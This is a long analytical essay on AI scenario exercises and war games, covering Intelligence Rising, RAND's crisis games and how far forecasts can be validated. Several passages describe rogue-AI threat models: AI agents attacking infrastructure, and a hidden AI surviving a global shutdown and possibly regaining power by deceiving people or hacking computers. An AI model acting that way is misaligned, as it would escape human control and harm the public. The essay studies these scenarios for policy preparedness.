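Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Races were normal, and companies competed for researchers and chips. In most games, governments backed companies from their own country. Teams constantly stole one another's models and algorithms, and many victims found out only near the end that they had lost their lead. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from deploying transformative AI. China invaded Taiwan in about a third of the most recent games, mainly over chips, and in a few games somebody used nuclear weapons.

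Cooperation usually came too late. Governments negotiated in the last turns, under time pressure, and rarely found terms that satisfied both sides. A few games produced an agreement to slow AI down or build it jointly. The facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. The inspectors in *AI 2040: Plan A* are meant to prevent this kind of cheating. The best endings followed years of trust-building and a treaty with strong verification, or a pause before AI reached human level. The facilitators concede that such caution may be less realistic.

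Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although in almost all games the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the choice of waiting. Almost every game also had at least one team that championed AI safety, and many players worked in the field or were training to. But players in the final hour have a reason to deploy that a real company lacks, because the game is about to end and they will never see what waiting would have achieved.

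### Results that the rules helped to produce

Many of the other patterns owe more to the design of the game.

| Pattern in the games | Rule that encouraged it |
|---|---|
| Companies moved faster than governments could regulate them | The designers made this happen unless governments acted early |
| China took over its AI companies more easily than America did | American teams faced extra checks representing Congress and the courts |
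| American policy changed abruptly after elections | Every two turns, a die roll could change the president |
| Teams accumulated military, cyber and soft power | These counted towards winning |

The designers had reasons for these rules, citing cars and social media, for instance, as technologies that regulators were slow to control. But when companies then outpace governments in most games, this shows only that the rule works as intended and adds no evidence that real governments will fall behind.

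The moderator's rulings raise the same problem. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator ruled that this raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The link between the ban and an invasion was the moderator's theory, and another moderator might have ruled that China would become more cautious.

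The choice of players also affects the results. Teams playing China tended to take safety seriously, and the facilitators found them more predictable than the American teams. But apart from one game in Singapore and eight held entirely online, all the games were for groups in Europe or the United States. Many players were visibly less comfortable playing China, and even Americans struggled to switch from playing a Democratic president to playing a Republican one. The careful Chinese government in these games therefore largely reflects Western ideas about China. The facilitators nevertheless say that running the games has made them more accepting of China "winning" an AI race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. Games with so few Chinese players are weak evidence for changing their minds about this.

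Most of the evidence comes from the memories of three people who helped design the game, ran it and co-wrote the paper. Facilitators were supposed to fill in a form about the main events after each game, but they did so for only 17 of the 43. A fourth author, who had not run any games, gave each facilitator their own forms to reread. Each then wrote down answers to three questions, such as which storylines kept recurring, and the three grouped their answers together. Writing separately first was a sensible precaution, but they had already been discussing the games with each other for years. They also report most frequencies in words such as "often". People remember dramatic games, such as those with a nuclear war, better than uneventful ones that end in a treaty.

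Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge nearly all of this and would like other teams to run similar games for comparison. They also admit that the game represents big companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, although smaller start-ups led much of the real progress.

### RAND's games about the day after

RAND's games begin with a crisis already under way. This format, called "The Day After", comes from RAND's work on nuclear proliferation, and *Strategic Information Warfare* describes its later use for an information warfare crisis. RAND's AI series, Infinite Potential, is based on the assumption that the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the American government to deal with mainly in advance, so most policy will be made in response to particular incidents. The games let players practice responding to such incidents.

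A typical game has 10 to 16 players, lasts two hours and needs no preparation. The players usually act as the American president's senior security advisers, in a world 12 to 18 months ahead that is otherwise much like the present. An expert briefs them, they discuss what to recommend, and then the situation changes and they discuss it again. Rich Girven, a member of the RAND team, describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". He says RAND had run 52 games with nine scenarios by the time it published its first report on the series in October 2025, taking up more than 1,400 hours of players' time.

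The table summarises the published results. The last row is a related European project that used the same format.

| Scenario | Games | Crisis | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, then an American company says it has got there and wants government help | Government needs its own way to check claims about AI |
| Robot Insurgency | 4, with 50 players | AI agents outside human control attack infrastructure worldwide | Government needs to identify an attacker quickly |
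| Viral Uplift | 10, with 119 players | A virus designed by AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while others race to build similar weapons | Early warning of new diseases is the highest priority |
| Economic Crisis, and Business and Civil Society | 26 | AGI severely disrupts the economy | Job losses could overwhelm existing safety nets |
| FlowGPT | 3, with 15 to 20 officials each | Criminals exploit an AI model that the government has funded | Governments need agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis |

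*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in Two Moonshots, players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. The players also disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they defined AGI differently.

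The players in Viral Uplift had a similar disagreement about what AI changes. They debated whether AI transforms biological threats or only makes existing ones worse, and whether governments should restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2026).

In the European games, senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026), Shamir, van Soest and colleagues report that without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis instead of responding to it. The state had backed FlowGPT, so acting against its developer meant admitting that the state had chosen the wrong product. The ministers also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. In the second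 turn, a rival released an equally capable model with few safeguards that anyone could download, so the ministers no longer had a single company to put pressure on.

The 26 economic games took place between April 2025 and May 2026, with players from government, business and civil society. *Infinite Potential*, by Sytsma and three RAND colleagues (2026), concludes that economic disruption from AGI could outpace every tool the American government now has. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers very quickly. The designers had already assumed severe economic disruption, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The players' doubts about safety nets are more informative, because many players knew the institutions involved.

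In these games, unlike in most of the economic scenarios in the previous section, AI might not stay under control. Sytsma's report covers a period in which "technical control" might collapse along with economic stability and public trust.

### Robot Insurgency and AI outside human control

Robot Insurgency deals with loss of control most directly. In the first turn, unknown attackers hijack cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Similar attacks occur in other countries. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attacks without human direction. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. Nobody knows what they want, and they do not communicate.

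In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) found that the players' first-turn advice depended mostly on whom they suspected of the attack. If it was China, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to move quickly to deter China around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. A government cannot easily mobilise against China and cooperate with it in the same week, so a wrong guess could be disastrous. The players therefore looked for measures that would help in every case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have reached.

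In the second turn, players in all four games wanted to strike back but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. In one game, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communications they would need to coordinate a response. In two games, some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous robots, while others feared that civilians would also destroy machines the country needed to recover. Many players thought an effective response might be almost impossible by then.

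The players also wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable systems but did not know which ones they were, or whether the government could shut them down. This finding is useful because whether anyone has a list of those systems and a way to switch them off does not depend on how the AI behaves.

Other findings depend more on the script. The players asked who was responsible because the designers had hidden the answer. Smith and colleagues say they chose to "lean into" loss of control, although nobody knows what form it might take. The appearance of a rogue AI in the game is therefore not evidence that one is likely. The mix of players also matters. By the report's count, 33 of the 50 were analysts and only 17 were current or former government officials.

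Four games are also too few to show what other groups would do. Even if only half of all such groups would ask for a private channel to Beijing, there is about a 6 per cent chance that all four would. RAND plans to run the scenario again with changes, such as giving the players a way to identify the attacker quickly. The original players' requests for this capability don't show that it would help, but comparing the new games with the originals could.

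### A worldwide shutdown that came too late

Robot Insurgency stops before anyone learns whether the response works. A game in Washington based on *AI 2027* went further. According to one player, the participants included well-known AI thinkers and current or former government officials. An AI in the game went rogue so openly that nobody could miss the warning. The players agreed to shut AI down worldwide and unplugged all the servers.

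But they needed a few months to secure everything, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone and regain power. They had also switched off every other AI that might have been able to compete with it.

Many plans for controlling AI rely on a warning that frightens governments into acting. In this game the players got the warning and acted on it, but they still thought they had lost, because they had not prepared to find every copy of the rogue AI. Leaving other AI systems running might have helped them fight it, but they would have had to trust powerful systems they did not understand. An official who had only read a proposal for an emergency shutdown might not have thought of either problem.

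The defeat itself proves much less, because nobody played out the AI's return to power. The players' view that it would probably succeed depends on how capable they thought a superintelligence would be with very little hardware. The hidden AI would face the same shortage of chips that helps keep Agent-4 in its data centre in *AI 2027*, so it could improve itself only slowly. It would have to win mostly with the abilities it already had, perhaps by deceiving people or breaking into other computers.

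Different rules could have led to a different ending. If the facilitator had let the players find the last copies in a week, they might have left believing that an emergency shutdown works. Policymakers can still learn from the game by asking what each ending depends on, such as how long a search would take and how small a computer the AI could run on. Engineers can study both questions without running another game.

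### Mistaking the game for evidence

Even many similar results can be misleading. Suppose all 43 games of Intelligence Rising gave some team the choice of delaying deployment. If teams chose to delay in 7 per cent of such games, the chance of seeing no delays in 43 would be about 4 per cent. So delays are probably rare in this game, with these rules and players. But more games of the same kind would not reduce the uncertainty about real companies, which comes from the differences between the game and the world.

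The problem gets worse if a language model runs the game. The model may play some of the roles and also rule on what happens, so its output determines both what an actor attempts and what happens as a result. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that nobody should use such a game to inform policy or crisis response without an auditable case that it is safe to do so. The dangers include rulings that nobody can explain and escalation caused by the referee. Human facilitators can also escalate a crisis through their rulings, but players can ask them for their reasons. Matlin would use these games to look for faults in AI agents that might influence real decisions, though finding none would not prove that the agents were safe.

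In October, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that AI companies were also preparing for the aftermath of a major AI incident. According to *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026), the companies expect one within 6 to 12 months, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water.

Lawson thinks cybersecurity policy has followed the same script for thirty years, in which catastrophe is inevitable, the public panics, and Washington acts only in the aftermath or out of fear of it. News media then treat the scenario as evidence of the threat because serious people are worried. This is a fair warning about how people use such exercises. RAND's players also worried about public panic in two of the four Robot Insurgency games, but neither the game nor their worry shows that the public would panic. The exercises can still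 be useful, because a company that cannot reach its own engineers during a rehearsal has found a real fault, even if the disaster it rehearsed is unlikely.

### Do players change their minds?

There is little published evidence that these games change what people believe or do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that big changes in belief are possible. They report that players became more willing to discuss transformative AI as a real possibility, more aware of cybersecurity and computing power, and humbler about their plans, because other teams often disrupted those plans. Players who began by discussing data privacy and biased algorithms usually moved on to catastrophic risks.

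But these are the facilitators' impressions, gathered during and immediately after the games. The rules also partly explain the change of subject, since the AI gets stronger every turn. The team is studying the game's effects with surveys and interviews, which should provide better evidence.

Even if players did change their minds, that would not show that they had learned something true. Intelligence Rising aims both to explore possible futures and to make people aware of catastrophic risk. Its designers deliberately made AI progress faster than their own median forecasts so that players would take rapid progress more seriously. They later found that actual progress had been closer to the game's pace than to those forecasts. The players may therefore have left with more accurate beliefs, but the technique would have been just as persuasive if the game's pace had turned out to be wrong.

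A better test would question players before the game, just after it and some months later, and compare them with people who had spent the same time reading a briefing. It would also track what the players did at work. RAND's facilitators ask players at the end of a game to reconsider their first decisions, which shows whether players change their minds but not whether the change lasts. Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five plans that the Robot Insurgency players wanted the American government to have, but do not report whether the game has led any agency to start work on any of them.

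## How far a scenario can be validated

How to check a scenario depends on its purpose. Kokotajlo and his co-authors offered *AI 2027* as their best guess, so events can count against it. The British scenarios assume that the UK government does nothing new, so if one came true, it might only mean that ministers had not acted on it.

| Exercise | Aim | Method | Futures | Probabilities | Main checks |
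|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | Best guess | Narrative written year by year | 1 | None for the story | Scoring against events |
| *AI 2027* | Best guess, public debate | Narrative written forward, with war games and research supplements | 2 endings | For dates and some steps | Trends, reviewers, scoring against events |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Recommend a policy | Narrative built around a chosen goal | 1 | 3 to 15 per cent, depending on the author | Incentives of each actor, reviewers |
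| UK government sets | Stress-test policies | Morphological analysis and an expert vote | 5 in each set | None | Consistency, expert workshops |
| Centre for Future Generations | Show policymakers how futures diverge | Morphological analysis of nine yes-or-no questions | 10 endings | None | Consistency, 20 outside experts |
| Threshold 2030 | Explore economic effects | Workshop on three levels of AI | 3 | Separate forecasts for 2030 | Discussion among participants |
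| *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* | Estimate effects on output and wages | Economic model | 3 | None | Equations, comparison with a public survey |
| Citrini memo | Warn investors | Fictional memo | 1 | None | Critics' replies |
| Intelligence Rising | Explore and teach | Role-play | 1 per game, 43 games | Odds for dice rolls | Facilitators' recollections |
| RAND's Infinite Potential | Prepare officials for a crisis | Role-play from a scripted crisis | 9 scenarios by October 2025 | None | Repeated games with different players |

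Only the first two have been systematically compared with events. Nobody seems to have published evidence that users of any of the ten later made better decisions.

### Consistency, expert review and measured trends

A consistency check can show that a future contradicts itself. Morphological analysis does this for end states, but the events leading to an end state can also be inconsistent. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) gives an example based on the 1973 oil crisis, in which a united group of oil producers imposes an embargo and later splits up. Each event is possible when it happens, but the story now has a divided group enforcing a joint embargo. Only a rule that covers the whole sequence will detect this.

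Passing such a test does not make a future likely. The Citrini memo and Bloch's reply are both coherent, though they describe opposite economies. The result also depends on the tester's beliefs, which is why the Centre for Future Generations excluded rogue AI from its slowest futures and the British government did not.

Reviewers can correct mistakes and suggest outcomes that the writers missed, but they are much less able to confirm that a scenario is likely. In their review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (RAND, April 2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 95 predictions about the arrival of advanced AI, which found the experts' predictions "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions". AI researchers know the technology but not forecasting, while skilled forecasters don't know the technology. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical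 basis for giving either group's judgement more weight.

Experts may deserve more trust on some subjects than on others. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) found in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* that accuracy fell faster over time on topics where experts had no advantage even in the short run. If AI is similar, a reviewer's short-range forecasts are worth checking before relying on the long-range ones. Independent reviewers are also hard to find in such a small field. Kokotajlo commented on both the Centre's scenarios and RAND's review, although RAND also had comments from Narayanan, who disagrees with him.

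The parts of a scenario that extend measured trends have the firmest support. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, which is good evidence for assuming a few more years of growth. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as highly robust signals. They rate the continuing link between computing power and performance as medium, and specific dates for AGI and forecasts of its economic impact as low. The ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, and a robust signal can still be a poor guide to dates.

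Trends in benchmark scores are less reliable, because developers may train for the test. In one study that Sarma and colleagues cite, researchers hid answer options from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge. GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing option 57 per cent of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions during training. A scenario that extrapolates from such scores may therefore project the effect of this training as well as real ability.

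### Scoring against events

Scoring is the strictest of these checks, and it showed that AI progress in 2025 was only about 65 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*. But nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because it has not arrived yet and would arrive only once. Sarma and colleagues add that a forecaster who does well on short, precise questions, such as whether a model will pass 90 per cent on a benchmark by a certain date, may do badly on long, vague ones.

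A whole scenario is even harder to score, because even a good writer's scenarios will usually fail. Suppose that a skilled writer's scenarios come roughly true 10 per cent of the time and a poor writer's 1 per cent of the time. A single success is then ten times as likely to come from the skilled writer, but a single failure is almost no evidence either way, since the two writers fail 90 and 99 per cent of the time. A success is also much weaker evidence if readers picked it out of many scenarios afterwards, as may have happened with Kokotajlo's 2021 essay.

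### Detail makes a story more convincing and less probable

Even if each of a story's ten steps has a 90 per cent chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has only about a 35 per cent chance of coming true. Readers may still find a longer story more believable, because each event helps to explain the next.

In experiments published in 1983, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that America and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because relations are suspended in both. Yet the second group's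 average estimate was more than three times as high as the first group's.

Tversky and Kahneman asked the forecasters a similar question about oil, and asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia about floods. The averages in the table are geometric means.

| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Break in relations: 0.14 per cent | Invasion of Poland and a break in relations: 0.47 per cent |
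| Forecasters | 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption: 0.22 per cent | Dramatic rise in oil prices and the same fall: 0.36 per cent |
| Students | North American flood that drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2 per cent | Californian earthquake that causes such a flood: 3.1 per cent |

Tversky and Kahneman think people naturally ask how likely the effect would be if the cause had already happened. That probability may be high, and it raises their estimate for the two events together. Some people might have misread "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion", but *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the experiment, points out that the first group never saw the version with the invasion.

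The experiments show that adding a cause to a scenario can raise people's estimates of its probability when it should lower them. But the scenarios were one sentence long, and participants chose from nine broad ranges of probability, so the results do not show how much a long, carefully argued scenario would raise estimates, especially among readers who know about the problem.

Tversky and Kahneman also warn that scenarios draw attention away from outcomes that can happen in many different ways. Suppose there were 20 independent ways to lose control of AI, each with a 2 per cent chance of happening. A scenario about any one of them would almost certainly be wrong, but there would be about a 33 per cent chance of at least one happening. A reader of *AI 2027* could therefore overestimate the chance of its particular plot and still underestimate the chance of losing control. Tversky and Kahneman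 accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities.

### Several scenarios can inflate probabilities too

Writing several scenarios does not solve this problem by itself. In *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock had political experts imagine many possible futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. According to a summary on Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 per cent before the exercise, as they should for outcomes that cover every possibility and do not overlap. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent.

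To bring that total back to 100, an expert would have to cut a probability of 40 per cent to about 25. The experts had also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, so their accuracy fell. The exercise most harmed the forecasts of open-minded specialists in the subject. These experts usually forecast better than those with one big theory, but the theorists' habit of dismissing strange possibilities protected them. This should worry anyone who runs scenario workshops about AI, since open-minded specialists are the obvious people to invite.

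A later experiment, with Tetlock among the researchers, was more favourable. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to nine groups in the first year of a forecasting tournament. Some received no training, some a 45-minute lesson on probability, and others a 45-minute lesson on scenarios. The scenario lesson taught volunteers to imagine more futures and use decision trees, and warned them against letting the probabilities of competing outcomes add up to more than 100 per cent, as Tetlock's experts had done.

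Across 85 questions about world events, people with scenario training were slightly more accurate than those with no training and slightly less accurate than those with probability training. Forecasts were scored from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible), and answering "50 per cent" to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. Among people who worked alone, the average score for forecasts made in a question's first week was 0.44 with no training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. In the middle two weeks, scenario training made no difference to this group's average score, while probability training improved it from 0.40 to 0.36. The researchers dropped the scenario lesson in the second year.

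So imagining more futures doesn't have to harm people's judgement if they also learn to keep their probabilities consistent. But the tournament's questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, while most scenarios about advanced AI cover several years.

### Can one scenario stand for a family of futures?

Scenario writers can reply that nobody should multiply the probabilities of all the steps, because a scenario stands for a family of similar futures and many of its details are only examples. If only three of the ten steps matter to the conclusion, the chance that all three happen is 73 per cent. If any eight of the ten are enough and the steps are independent, the chance is 93 per cent.

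A scenario can be defended as standing for a family of futures only if the writer says in advance which futures belong to the family. In *AI 2027*, for example, Chinese spies steal Agent-2. If there is no theft but China catches up through its own research, a defender could reasonably say that only the race mattered. If China falls far behind, the defender could say that competition between American companies has the same effect. After enough of these substitutions, no result would count against the scenario.

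Futures with similar plots can also end very differently. The two endings of *AI 2027* diverge at a single close vote, so a family of futures broad enough to allow for small changes in the plot would include both human extinction and survival. The reply is convincing for the scenario's general claims, such as that AI will speed up AI research and that rivalry will discourage any pause, but it gives little support to either ending.

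### Do people who use scenarios make better decisions?

Many planners use scenarios to make better decisions and care much less about probabilities. Researchers have written a great deal about whether this works. *Scenario Planning in Organization*, a scoping review, cites a 2023 article in *Futures* in which Cordova-Pozo and Rouwette review other reviews of scenario planning and its effectiveness. But several reviewers have found the underlying research weak.

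Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, found that most of the literature explains how to do scenario planning and asserts that it helps, but rarely offers robust evidence for the features it recommends. Much of the research relies on accounts from practitioners, who are not the best judges of whether their own workshops were worth the money. Balarezo and Nielsen (2017), in *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention*, consider such accounts often biased.

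Evidence from government is also limited. Lempert, Hallsworth and colleagues reviewed 52 evaluative studies for the European Environment Agency in *Looking back on looking forward* and found a shortage of research on the influence of scenarios. Oliver (2023) sees only tenuous evidence that organisations successfully put scenario work into their strategies. Even clear proof of influence would not show that scenarios improve decisions, because a scenario can also make a decision worse.

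Scenario planning may still work. Shell may well have benefited from expecting an oil crisis, but nobody can rerun the 1970s without the scenarios. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023) argue for experiments, which could provide the missing comparison. Researchers might give 40 policy teams the same problem and have half work through scenarios while the others spend the same time on an ordinary briefing. Judges who did not know which teams had used scenarios would then assess the plans.

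Such an experiment could show whether scenarios lead to plans with fewer gaps or more alternatives. It would be harder to show that the plans were better for a world with superintelligence, because the judges would have to guess what that world would need. Researchers could start with decisions about AI whose results appear within a year or two, such as how a hospital should introduce an automated diagnosis system.

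### Adding forecasts to four futures

In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute tried to make scenarios more useful to policymakers by combining them with forecasts. They held a two-day workshop where about 20 AI experts, policy experts and professional forecasters discussed four possible states of the world in 2030. The organisers based these on two uncertainties. The first was how fast takeoff would be and whether one actor or several would lead it, and the second was whether companies and countries would cooperate or compete.

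The experts listed and ranked the developments that would push the world towards each state. The organisers then looked for actions by the American government or leading AI companies that could affect the top twenty or so, and turned these actions into forecasting questions. They defined vague terms precisely. For example, an actor counted as at the forefront if it had done a training run with computing power within a factor of ten of the run that produced transformative AI.

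This gives a scenario parts that can be checked against events, even if the whole story never comes true. It also lets forecasters compare policies. In a comparison of hardware policies, forecasters put the chance of more than ten actors being at the forefront in 2030 at 51 and 68 per cent, presumably with and without the policies respectively.

But only five or six people answered each question on average, and the organisers warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience". The published figures are medians, which can change a lot in so small a group. If five people gave probabilities of 30, 40, 51, 68 and 80 per cent, for example, the median would be 51. Replacing the person who said 40 with someone who said 75 would raise it to 68, so one different participant could have produced the whole apparent effect of the policies.

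One group also wrote a full story about a lasting pause. In it, OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025, and terrorists use a similar model in 2026 to blackmail politicians in several countries. The scandal leads to an international treaty that bans very large training runs. China, in the story, is at least five years behind and has not yet matched GPT-4. The date for GPT-5 was about right, but that accuracy did not extend to the balance of power. By 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind, and there is no such treaty.

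### RAND's advice on using unproven forecasts

Sarma and colleagues think AI forecasting lacks most of the checks that more mature fields rely on. Single teams or individuals usually produce the influential models, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, find coding errors or test different assumptions. titotal's critique of the model behind *AI 2027* shows how much such a check can find. RAND's review proposes that independent institutions do this work routinely.

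In the meantime, Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts as material for scenarios, not as dates to plan around. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its odds. They choose contingencies that are plausible, would have serious consequences and would need preparation. Sarma and colleagues want governments to prepare for an early arrival of AGI in the same way.

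They also want governments to decide in advance which observations should make them reconsider, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks without help, or automating more than half of AI research. Forecasters could help by asking conditional questions, because a 20 per cent chance of some event is of little use to a minister who does not know whether any available policy would change it.

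The review also gives the case against preparing too much. Money spent on a speculative danger cannot go to a present one, and hasty regulation may favour large companies over start-ups. If the imagined disaster is bad enough, it can seem to justify almost any precaution. Sarma and colleagues therefore favour measures that would help whenever AGI arrives, such as hiring technical staff and building the capacity to test AI systems.

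This is good advice for cheap measures, but a department that cannot prepare for everything must still judge which contingencies are more likely. The comparison with Taiwan is also limited because military planners know a lot about ships, missiles and the island's coast, while nobody has observed an AGI.

Language models did the primary drafting of RAND's review. The researchers had to correct wrong or invented citations, outdated facts and overstated claims, and each co-author then checked every reference. They saw no systematic bias in the errors but acknowledge that the models might share blind spots, which would be harder to find than a false citation.

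### When publishing a scenario changes what happens

A scenario can help bring about the future it describes. The closest precedent Sarma and colleagues discuss is Moore's Law, which Gordon Moore called "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". It began as his observation about progress in computer chips. The American semiconductor industry later planned around it, and companies expected to lose ground if they did not keep up.

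Forecasts of rapid AI progress can attract money and talent, which speeds up that progress. The Citrini memo may have moved share prices for a week. Sarma and colleagues also see benefits, because people who expect the same timeline can coordinate safety research, investment and new rules. But forecasters and AI companies belong to the same social circles, so they can make the same mistakes and reinforce them.

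A prediction can fulfil itself only if the people who believe it can make it happen. Chip companies could do so because they controlled their own research. A race between America and China is similar, since each government has more reason to race if it believes the other will. Self-fulfilment is therefore a serious concern for *AI 2027* and any other scenario that treats the race as normal. It is less of a concern for *AI 2027*'s claim that Agent-4 develops goals of its own, unless AI systems learn such behaviour from stories in their training data.

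A scenario can also prevent what it describes. Suppose an AI company reads about the theft of Agent-2 in *AI 2027*, improves its security and never suffers a theft. Someone grading the scenario would mark the prediction wrong, even though it had helped. But the grader would see the same result if a theft had never been likely. A writer should therefore get credit for a warning only if somebody can show who acted on it and what they changed.

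Publishing several outcomes, and saying which choices lead to each, is a better protection than keeping alarming scenarios private, because it helps readers see that a race is not inevitable. Secrecy would prevent the public from influencing the story, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking it, and companies could still write their own. The writer can also state that the forecast assumes nobody acts, as the British government did for its own policies.

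### Can software cover more futures?

A workshop usually produces three to five narratives, so it can easily miss the future that actually happens. Software such as Polyscene can search through many more. Analysts first describe the actors, what they want, the events that can happen and the conditions each event requires. The software then finds every distinct outcome the actors can reach within a fixed number of events, and writes one scenario for each. It doesn't rank the scenarios by likelihood, so familiar futures get no preference. The analysts can run it again when conditions change.

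Abdelwahed and colleagues tested Polyscene on wars between six countries, which form 15 pairs. Each pair can be at war or not, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible combinations. Starting from the countries' relations on 1 January 2021 and allowing up to five events, Polyscene produced eight narratives, which together included wars between five of the pairs. Three wars broke out among these countries over the next five years, and all three were among those five pairs. Five pairs picked at random would have had about a 2 per cent chance of including all three.

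But random choice is a low standard, because anyone who followed the news in 2021 would have known which countries were hostile to each other. The researchers also published their model after the wars, so hindsight may have influenced which events they allowed. A fairer test would be to publish the scenarios before the events and compare them with a list from regional experts.

Their test on shipping routes is less impressive. The set for the Suez Canal included both the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea from December 2023. But it had only three outcomes: the route closes, ships take another route, or both. These cover every possible combination of the two disruptions, so it would have been hard to miss either. The set missed the factory stoppages of January 2024, which a manufacturer would have most wanted to foresee.

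IBM's Scenario Planning Advisor groups large numbers of generated plans into scenarios, but relies on estimates of how likely the events are. Language models can write a readable scenario in seconds, but Abdelwahed and colleagues report that the results often contradict themselves or include invented facts. More scenarios also mean more reading, and Tetlock's experts gave inconsistent probabilities after considering far fewer scenarios than a computer can produce.

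Software improves coverage of the combinations that follow from the analysts' description, but it can't add an actor or event they left out. If they describe a world in which only companies and governments make decisions, the software can generate a million scenarios without producing one in which an AI system acts on its own goals.

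## The criticism that scenarios avoid loss of control and catastrophe

One criticism of scenarios about advanced AI is that their designers repeatedly choose to leave out loss of control. They describe AI that transforms work, science and war, then stop or change the subject at the point where people might lose control of it. The strongest version of this criticism applies even if loss of control is unlikely. A minister who reads five futures may assume that they cover everything important, and so take an outcome less seriously because it is missing. If the missing outcome is also the worst one, the exercise leaves her unprepared for the event that would do the most harm.

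A set of scenarios that includes rapid AI progress but omits catastrophe may leave out a large risk, and one that many experts take seriously. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 10 per cent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly by 2030, where a catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Under the same assumption of rapid progress, the figure for a catastrophe from any cause was 15 per cent, so these experts attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI. However, nobody has a track record on such questions, and some of the forecasters expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first.

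### Who makes the charge

Few people have published this criticism of a named set of scenarios. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, though they criticize Britain's official register of national risks. They write that the assessment behind the register leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk that officials judge less likely than once in 100,000 years. It also treats AI as a slow background pressure rather than a possible emergency. In their view, these rules exclude "by definition" the AI events that are hardest to anticipate.

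The likelihood rule alone would probably not exclude an AI catastrophe. The experts' 10 per cent, spread evenly over the years to 2100, is about 1 in 700 a year. Even if rapid progress has only a 10 per cent chance, and there is no danger without it, the risk is still about 1 in 7,000 a year, or 14 times the register's minimum. The two-year limit matters more because it excludes any later danger, however likely.

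Mengesha and colleagues have a different complaint about *AI Scenarios 2030*. They say it explores possible worlds without working out what a government would need to be able to do in them, though they accept that exploring may be a necessary first step.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota make the charge more generally in a Canadian report, *AI National Security Scenarios*. They chose their scenarios to highlight "largely neglected" risks, and they warn that dismissing or minimising the dangers will not give the public more confidence in AI, but they do not say who has been doing this. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) makes a similar complaint about the AI Futures Project itself, saying that its November forecast update buries the existential threat under paragraphs of dry qualifiers.

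The criticism is not true of all scenarios. *AI 2027*, the British Take-Off scenario and RAND's Robot Insurgency all include AI that people do not control. The Centre for Future Generations devotes one of its endings to loss of control and warns in its key findings that this could happen without better safeguards. But many exercises do leave out the catastrophe itself, even when they include the events leading up to it, and some designers' reasons for this are better than others.

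### Five ways catastrophe drops out

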